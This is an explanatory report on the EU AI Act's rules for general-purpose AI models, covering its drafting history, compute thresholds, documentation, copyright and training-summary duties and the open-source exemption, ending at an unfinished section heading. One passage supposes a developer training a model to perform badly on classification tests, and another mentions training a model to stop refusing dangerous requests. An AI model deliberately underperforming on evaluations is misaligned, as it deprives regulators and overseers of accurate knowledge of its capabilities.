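# The EU AI Act and binding law for developers of frontier AI

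## How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles concern particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a robot operate on a patient. One chapter instead covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform many unrelated tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The chapter made the EU the first major market to place binding safety duties on developers of the most capable models. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that breach them.

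The chapter on models came late. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 contained nothing like it, and the finished Act still shows the join.

### A law that sorts AI by use

The AI Act is a regulation, the most direct form of EU legislation. Every regulation ends with the statement that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", including the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Companies in all 27 countries must obey a regulation from the date in its text, and no national parliament has to pass anything first. A directive, the other main form, sets an aim that each country writes into its own law, so the results differ between countries. Under the AI Act, member states appoint supervisors and set penalties for many breaches, but the duties are the same everywhere.

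The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely across borders. It therefore looks much like product-safety law, with technical standards, conformity assessments and market surveillance. Most of its duties are tied to the moment a company places something on the market.

Those duties are heavier or lighter depending on what the AI is for. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, the next level, are lawful but heavily regulated. A system can be high-risk because of its use (sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan) or because it is a safety component of a product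 such as a medical device or a lift. Its provider must manage the risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and go through a conformity assessment. A third group of systems carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and makers of image generators must mark the output as synthetic. The Act leaves everything else, such as spam filters, almost unregulated.

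This scheme depends on "intended purpose", a term from product law. Article 3 of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines it as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation are the evidence of that intention. The definition works well for a CV sorter but hardly at all for a large language model, because the same model can translate a contract, write a program, tutor a child and sort CVs.

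The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, distinguishes a model, which is the trained core, from a system, which is the product somebody builds around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a language model that it rents from a large developer. If the law assigns duties only by use, the small firm is the provider of a high-risk system and owes the full set of duties. The large developer owes nothing, although it chose the training data and ran the training, neither of which the small firm can inspect. Some dangers also depend little on any declared use. A model that can help an attacker break into a computer network has that ability whether its developer markets it for coding or for homework.

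### From no duties to two tiers, 2021 to 2024

The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each adopt a position. Their negotiators then work out a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues.

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The first article listed prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules and market surveillance, but did not include models as a separate subject.

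Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, addressed this gap in November 2021. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added an article under which a general-purpose AI system would count as having no intended purpose, so placing one on the market would trigger none of the Act's requirements. Had that text become law, the most capable AI in Europe would have been the least regulated, at least until someone put it to a high-risk use.

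A year later, the governments had partly moved away from this. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), which ministers adopted on 6 December, would extend certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that other companies might integrate into high-risk ones. The requirements would apply only through an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation that would adapt them to such systems. The Commission would adopt this act after consulting and assessing the likely impact.

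Lawmakers had been redrafting the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the chatbot did not force the subject into the Act, as is often claimed. It can also have had little influence on the text the ministers adopted, because they met only six days after its release. Until then, the drafts had dealt with general-purpose systems and when the rules for high-risk uses should apply to them. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Parliament proposed regulating the models themselves.

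Parliament's version centred on the "foundation model", which it defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Providers of these models would have duties regardless of how the models were later used. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a lawyers' commentary written before the plenary vote, called this perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts, and in hindsight that looks right. Parliament adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

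The decisive trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December 2023 and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators took a break. By then, the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported, they had dealt with foundation models, and Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, although France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of the rules. The negotiators agreed on the whole Act during the night of 8 to 9 December.

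The negotiators kept the four levels of risk and added rules for models, as a summary on JD Supra noted at the time. A general-purpose model can't be classified by its use, and Mondaq's *EU AI Regulation* reported that they used computing power instead. The rules have two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model (the final text dropped "foundation model") must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, test it adversarially by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its large-scale risks.

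One company can therefore have duties under both the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems. OpenAI must follow the chapter on general-purpose models for its GPT models, and the transparency rules for ChatGPT, which is a system.

The formal steps took another half-year. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council did so on 21 May, the two institutions signed it on 13 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

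### The institutions

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU restated this when they amended the Act.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that carries out its work under the Act. It is not an independent agency, and under Article 3 every reference to the AI Office is legally a reference to the Commission. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources, and to report a year later on whether the EU might need a separate agency.

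The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states and advises them and the Commission. Governments sought to give it more autonomy in their 2022 draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*, but it remains an advisory body.

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. It also helps to classify and test models, a role the Commission described as central in its December 2023 statement, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

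National authorities supervise most AI systems, including most high-risk ones, but have no enforcement powers over models. Where the same company or corporate group develops both a model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises the system as well, with some exceptions in fields that have specialised regulators. Frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, will therefore deal mostly with the AI Office.

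### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts began to apply at different times. The dates below come from Articles 111 and 113, as amended in July 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the model duties, including fines; most transparency duties |
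| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

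The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them until August 2026. Article 113 set the earlier date for the chapter on these models but excluded Article 101, on fines, leaving it to the Act's general application date. The Commission's powers to demand documents and evaluate models also apply from that general date.

The transition period for older models depends on when the developer first offered the model in the EU. A developer that first offered a model in June 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, whereas the duties applied immediately to models first offered in September 2025. Leading developers replace their flagship models several times within such a period, so the extra time mostly benefits models that are being phased out.

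In the 2026 amendment, Parliament and the Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Press and law firms widely described the amendment as a postponement of the AI Act, a description that Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls incomplete. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

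The lawmakers' reasons, given in the preamble, were that the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late. They did not explain why they left the models alone, but neither problem was as serious there, because the Commission supervises models itself and a code for their providers had been available since July 2025.

### Law, code and promise

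Much public argument about "AI regulation" does not distinguish between rules that bind a company, documents that help it comply, and statements it makes about itself.

The AI Act is binding law. Its duties apply to every provider within their scope, whether or not the provider has agreed to them, and a public authority can punish a breach. A provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Binding law was an unusual choice when the EU made it. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

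The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary code tied to the AI Act. Companies that sign it can use it as evidence that they meet their duties under the Act. The same duties apply to companies that do not sign, but they must show compliance by other means. The code has less legal force than harmonised standards, the technical norms that EU product rules usually rely on. A company that follows such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it complies until they can show otherwise. In the 2026 amendment, Parliament and the Council stated that codes of practice grant no such presumption and have "limited legal effect". Under Article 101, the Commission must still take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

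The Act gives no such legal status to a company's own promises. Several developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. A developer can write one without consulting anybody and can later weaken or withdraw it. Even a promise made at a public body's request is not law. The Commission's AI Pact invites companies to comply with key parts of the Act, but it is voluntary and creates no duties of its own. A promise can gain legal weight, however, when a company uses it to meet a duty. If a developer presents its safety framework to the AI Office as its way of managing systemic risk and then abandons it, the Commission can demand to know what has replaced it.

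## Which models are covered, and when a model is presumed to carry systemic risk

The Act defines its two tiers of models by what the models can do. Capabilities are hard to measure, especially before a model exists, so the lawmakers and the Commission added thresholds for computing power, which largely decide whether a model falls under either tier.

### Three definitions

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer releases the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It sets no minimum number of tasks.

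Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", as quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission confirms that this standard is relative rather than fixed, so a model that led the field in 2024 may fall well short of it in 2026 without having changed.

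Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. A leading model that gives expert help with computer intrusion to anyone using any product built on it would plausibly meet this definition, while a chatbot that misinforms one shop's customers about refunds clearly would not.

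A model can be labelled "with systemic risk" before anyone has shown that it is dangerous, because under the Act, frontier capability is reason enough to require the developer to look for dangers.

### The 10^23 line for general-purpose models

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

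The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation (FLOP) as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". In practice, a FLOP is one addition or multiplication, and computer chips perform trillions of them each second.

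The figure is based on a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. The Commission looked at eight unnamed models of roughly that size and found that training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the eventual threshold, while one with only 600 million exceeded it because its developer had trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission preferred computation to a parameter count because computation reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data.

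The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were research projects by non-commercial groups, which the Act was not meant to cover. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gave the 10^23 threshold a year later.

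The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. The model generates text and its training used ten times the threshold, so the rule of thumb suggests that it is general-purpose. But if transcription is all it does well, the Commission does not consider it general-purpose, and its developer has none of the duties for general-purpose models. The same is true of models that only sharpen images or generate songs. A chess model does not meet the rule of thumb however much computation its training used, because it produces neither language nor pictures. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is covered if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

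### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model, is presumed to have high-impact capabilities until the provider shows otherwise.

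Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Providers usually know that a model will meet the condition before it does, because they reserve computing capacity for a large training run long before the run ends. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute before the run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute, because later training adds to the total. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

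Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It must support this with evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission also advises it to describe the model's size, architecture and training data. The obvious argument is that the model is far less capable than the best models of the time, despite the computation used to train it. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model with good protections still poses the risk they are meant to control. Safeguards therefore count only towards meeting the duties.

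The duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's arguments. If the provider succeeds, the duties end only on the day it is told, and it must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list, which includes the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the amount of computation, benchmarks and the model's reach. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the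 decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, and that provider also risks a fine.

The Commission has been able to take all these decisions since 2 August 2025. According to its *Article 52* page, it must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which Parliament or the Council can block. The July 2026 amendment left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

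### Working out the number

For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which developers split text. The formula multiplies by six because each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model.

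Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, so its provider has to notify the Commission. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text would take about 6.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold. The model would reach the threshold if the developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

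Developers may instead calculate training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes 50% utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

Under either method, the total includes all computation "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", according to the Act's preamble, so fine-tuning counts as well as the main training run. Computation spent generating private training data also counts, even if the developer discards some of the data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models do not count. The estimate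 must be accurate to within 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 for a model that had actually passed the threshold of 10^25.

Outsiders can rarely do these calculations for the newest models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, observed that only China's DeepSeek, among companies building specialised reasoning models, had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. Published estimates for the others are inferred from hardware, cost and performance, so the accuracy of any count of models above 10^25 depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

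The number of covered models seems likely to grow, though by how much is less clear. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the European Commission wrote that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter were citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. In the same statement, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. One developer may have a dozen such models, but hundreds of models would still suggest far more than a handful of companies.

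### When changing someone else's model makes a company a provider

Most companies that adapt a model do not become responsible for it. When a developer keeps training its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, with a single lifecycle that began at the main training run. When another company does the training, the Commission considers whether it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, again using computation as the indicator. That company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

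For the model with 405 billion parameters, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A software firm that uses 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.03 per cent of the original compute, to adapt the model to hospital records takes on no duties for it. A laboratory that uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for further training becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too. The laboratory must notify the Commission, but its documentation need only cover what it changed.

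If a modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold.

| Original model | Modifier knows the original figure? | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| With systemic risk, figure unknown | No | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk, 10^24 FLOP | Yes | about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
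| Without systemic risk, figure unknown | No | about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

A modifier that doesn't know the figure for a large model thus faces a stricter limit than one that does, so it has a reason to ask. Further training can also move a model into the higher category. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 4 × 10^24, it has used more than a third of the original amount. Inherited training counts towards the total, so the company's model has a total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

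The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and describes the rule as forward-looking. The harder problem is that the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the risk changes. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less computation than teaching it to read and reason, yet it may increase the risk a great deal. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, discusses comparing a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after modification, with computation as one possible proxy. Such comparisons would measure the changes relevant to the law more directly, but they would also require every small firm that fine-tunes a model to run a set of tests to learn whether it had any duties.

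### The case for counting computation

The argument for using computing power, or compute, starts from the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to capabilities at the frontier. The AI Office therefore has to know which models are at the frontier before they are released, because developers should assess risks before release. Benchmarks can't identify these models early enough, since a model has to exist before anyone can test it. The regulator needs a measure that correlates with capability and is available in advance.

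Erben and colleagues argue that compute meets this need better than any alternative. Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, has found that more compute tends to produce a more capable model. Developers can estimate the amount of compute before training, and a cloud company or other third party may be able to verify it without seeing the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold concentrates the duties on companies with the money to meet them.

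The claim about early measurement is the most secure of these. The link with cost has weakened as better chips have lowered the price of 10^25 operations. The whole argument depends on the link with capability, which most of the criticism addresses.

### Where the measure fails

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold misses some strong, efficiently trained models. As training budgets grow, ordinary models also cross a threshold meant for exceptional ones. Both can happen at once, so a threshold that covers too many models can still miss some that it should cover.

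Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, creates a more specific gap. Under the Commission's counting rules, the small model's total includes the computation used to generate private training data but not the computation used to train the large model. A company could train a large model with 10^26 FLOP and distil from it a small one with a counted total of only a few times 10^24 FLOP. If the small model has kept most of the large one's ability, its total is a poor indicator of what it can do.

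Computation used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, counts toward the threshold, at least where it updates the model's parameters. But a unit of it may not add the same capability as a unit used to train on ordinary text. Computation at run time does not count, because the threshold covers only computation used before release. Some models perform better when they work through a problem at length before answering, and the user or the developer can extend that work after release. Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation between capability and pre-training compute, the computation used in the main training run, has weakened for reasons of this kind.

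The Commission relies on figures from the developer, which stands to gain from a low estimate. A developer that reports nothing is even harder to catch than one that underreports. The same study suggests comparing estimates made by different methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Comparing estimates takes little effort, but it only helps once someone has declared the training run.

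CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects on principle to the compute thresholds, describing them as "unidimensional" and as a significant shift for a law first built on technologically neutral definitions. That description is fair, but without thresholds, companies would have to guess how officials would apply a neutral definition such as "significant generality" to particular models.

### A first filter

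The usual reply to these objections is that training compute only determines which providers must notify the Commission. A provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and has left open the option of using benchmarks later. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper on the German parliament's register, also supports using compute for now but asks for an alternative based on capabilities.

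This answers the complaint about unremarkable models above the threshold better than the one about powerful models below it. A company whose model is wrongly presumed to carry systemic risk knows about the presumption and has good reason to contest it. A strong model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to be reported on the basis of computation alone, although its provider must still notify the Commission if it has high-impact capabilities. If the provider does not, the Commission or the Scientific Panel has to notice the model and make a case for designating it. Even contested presumptions may become hard to process if hundreds of providers submit arguments, since each needs a reasoned decision.

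The safety chapter's lead drafters wanted the Commission to act before that happened. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In July 2025, they urged the Commission to raise or otherwise update the threshold, speed up rebuttals, explore measures other than compute or announce narrower enforcement priorities. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold regularly and setting it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Both proposals fit the Act's definition, which is tied to the most advanced models at any given time.

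They also reveal an awkward feature of that definition. Suppose a model can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Three years later, twenty cheaper models can do the same, and none of them is among the most advanced. Each is no less dangerous than the first, but a threshold that moves with the frontier would exempt them all from the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's 2024 questions and answers mention "potential societal adaptation" as a reason why the covered models may change over time. That may hold for some risks, since defenders can repair software once they know how a model attacks it, but it is a much less safe assumption for biology. Leaving the threshold at 10^25 keeps more of those older capabilities under supervision, but it also makes the list of covered models longer and fits the legal text less well.

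Measuring capabilities directly would help with part of this. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published six outside studies on how to apply the Act's definitions. One of them, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining results from many benchmarks into a few scores to identify high-impact capabilities. *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation* proposes measuring generality by testing models in four areas of cognition, including comprehension and logical reasoning. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* examines how widely people use a model, on the view that a bias that hardly matters in a niche product may matter a great deal in one that millions rely on.

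These are proposals by outside experts, and the Joint Research Centre states that they do not represent the Commission's position. The lobbying paper points out that models soon reach the top of the scale on benchmarks, that new benchmarks keep replacing old ones and that nobody has standardised them. A developer that wanted to avoid classification might also train its model to do badly on the tests that count. Compute use is harder to disguise, so it is likely to remain the trigger for notification, even if the Commission comes to rely on capability tests when it decides how to classify a notified model.

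## What every provider of a general-purpose model must document and disclose

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Only the summary has to be public.

### Documents for the authorities and for other companies

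The technical documentation is the most detailed of these documents and has the fewest readers. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires a provider to keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. Officials must keep the contents confidential.

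Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Taylor Wessing lists the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters among them. The provider must also explain how it obtained and selected the training data and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. It must state the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, according to the text that Prighter reproduces. Providers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed account of how they evaluated the model and what they found. The AI Office can also request the computation figure from a provider whose model supposedly falls just short of 10^25 FLOP.

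Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of information, which the European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists. It covers what the model can do, what uses the provider allows, which formats and lengths of input the model accepts, what a company needs to integrate it, the type and origin of the training data, the architecture, and the number of parameters. Developers of closed models rarely publish the architecture or the number of parameters, and Article 53 protects trade secrets, so a small customer may not learn everything on the list. A customer that thinks a provider has breached its duties can complain to the Commission.

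The Code of Practice's transparency chapter covers both sets of documents. Signatories can use a standard form, must keep old versions and generally have 14 days to answer a request, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*.

### The copyright policy

EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Developers rely on this exception when they train on web pages. Article 53 requires them to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for using state-of-the-art technology to detect and respect opt-outs. Rightsholders often opt out through robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site web crawlers may collect.

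Steptoe (2024) notes that the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so a developer can't avoid it by scraping European newspapers from a data centre in Texas. This reading comes from the Act's preamble. But copyright law is territorial, so a developer might contest how far the duty extends to copying done abroad.

Providers do not have to publish their copyright policy. Those that sign the Code's copyright chapter also promise not to bypass paywalls, to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites, to follow robots.txt, to limit infringing output and to accept complaints from rightsholders. They must also publish information about their crawlers. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office discussed this commitment with signatories in July 2026 and that rightsholders should in future receive automatic notice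 of changes. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Code's safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its copyright and documentation duties.

### What the training summary must name

The Act requires every provider to use the template for the public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, and the detail required depends on where the data came from.

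| Source of data | What the provider must name | What it may describe generally |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Every large dataset, with a link | Smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Nothing | Whether it has licences, and for which kinds of media |
| Other private datasets | Those already publicly known | All others |
| Pages it scraped from the web | Its crawlers, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The kinds of sites and content |
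| User data | Nothing | The services that collected the data |
| Synthetic data, which AI models generate | General-purpose models used, if they are on the market | Other models used |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all public data of its type, such as text or images. The provider gives the overall size of the training data only in broad bands. For text, these are under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion.

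The Commission chose these levels of detail to protect trade secrets while still giving people enough information to enforce their rights. It required little about licensed data because the rightsholders had signed the contracts and already knew about the use. Public datasets are no secret, so naming them does developers little harm. Scraped pages are harder because their owners may not know that a developer has taken anything, while the developer's choice of sites could be valuable to competitors. As a compromise, the Commission required a list of only the top domains. A developer that scraped ten million domains would still have to list a million, although the template allows a downloadable file.

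The provider does not have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that the provider tell rightsholders on request whether it scraped a domain missing from the list. The AI Office will not check whether a particular book or song was in the training data.

Providers must publish the summary by the time they place the model on the market, both on their website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further on data that changes the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

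### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, a day before the model reached the EU market. It follows the template's headings, reports the top size band for text, images, audio and video, and identifies GPTBot as the company's crawler. OpenAI also names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data.

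The gaps are in the parts that matter most to rightsholders. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI gives no link to it and does not state which of its periodic releases it used. The template requires a yes or no answer on licensing agreements, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that. It says its crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and does not explain who collected the earliest pages.

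OpenAI describes categories such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals" instead of providing the domain list. The template and the Commission's notice both specify a list of domain names and give "example.com" as the format. OpenAI could point out that the notice also describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", but that is a weak defence. A newspaper publisher can learn from OpenAI's document how to block GPTBot, but not whether its site was among the main sources.

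*GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades the document C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open models from the first two duties, the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require companies with many users to obtain separate permission, so many models whose weights are free to download don't qualify.

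The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for open models, because the public weights do not reveal what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected opt-outs.

Apertus, a family of models from the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative, shows how this works. Its developers released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits all four freedoms, and trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula in the previous section, its training compute was about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for systemic risk. If the release counts as a commercial activity, which a public project might dispute, the developers need only a copyright policy and a summary, and they have published the summary.

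The exemption ends if a model carries systemic risk. A developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, and anyone can strip out the safeguards, so openness may make a dangerous capability harder to contain. For such a model, the authorities need the evaluation results and training details that a public release may leave out. The licence of DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model from China, can therefore exempt it only if the model stays out of the systemic-risk category. If the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, DeepSeek would have to provide the full documentation and, unless it rebutted the presumption of systemic risk, meet the safety duties.

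### Representatives of providers outside the Union

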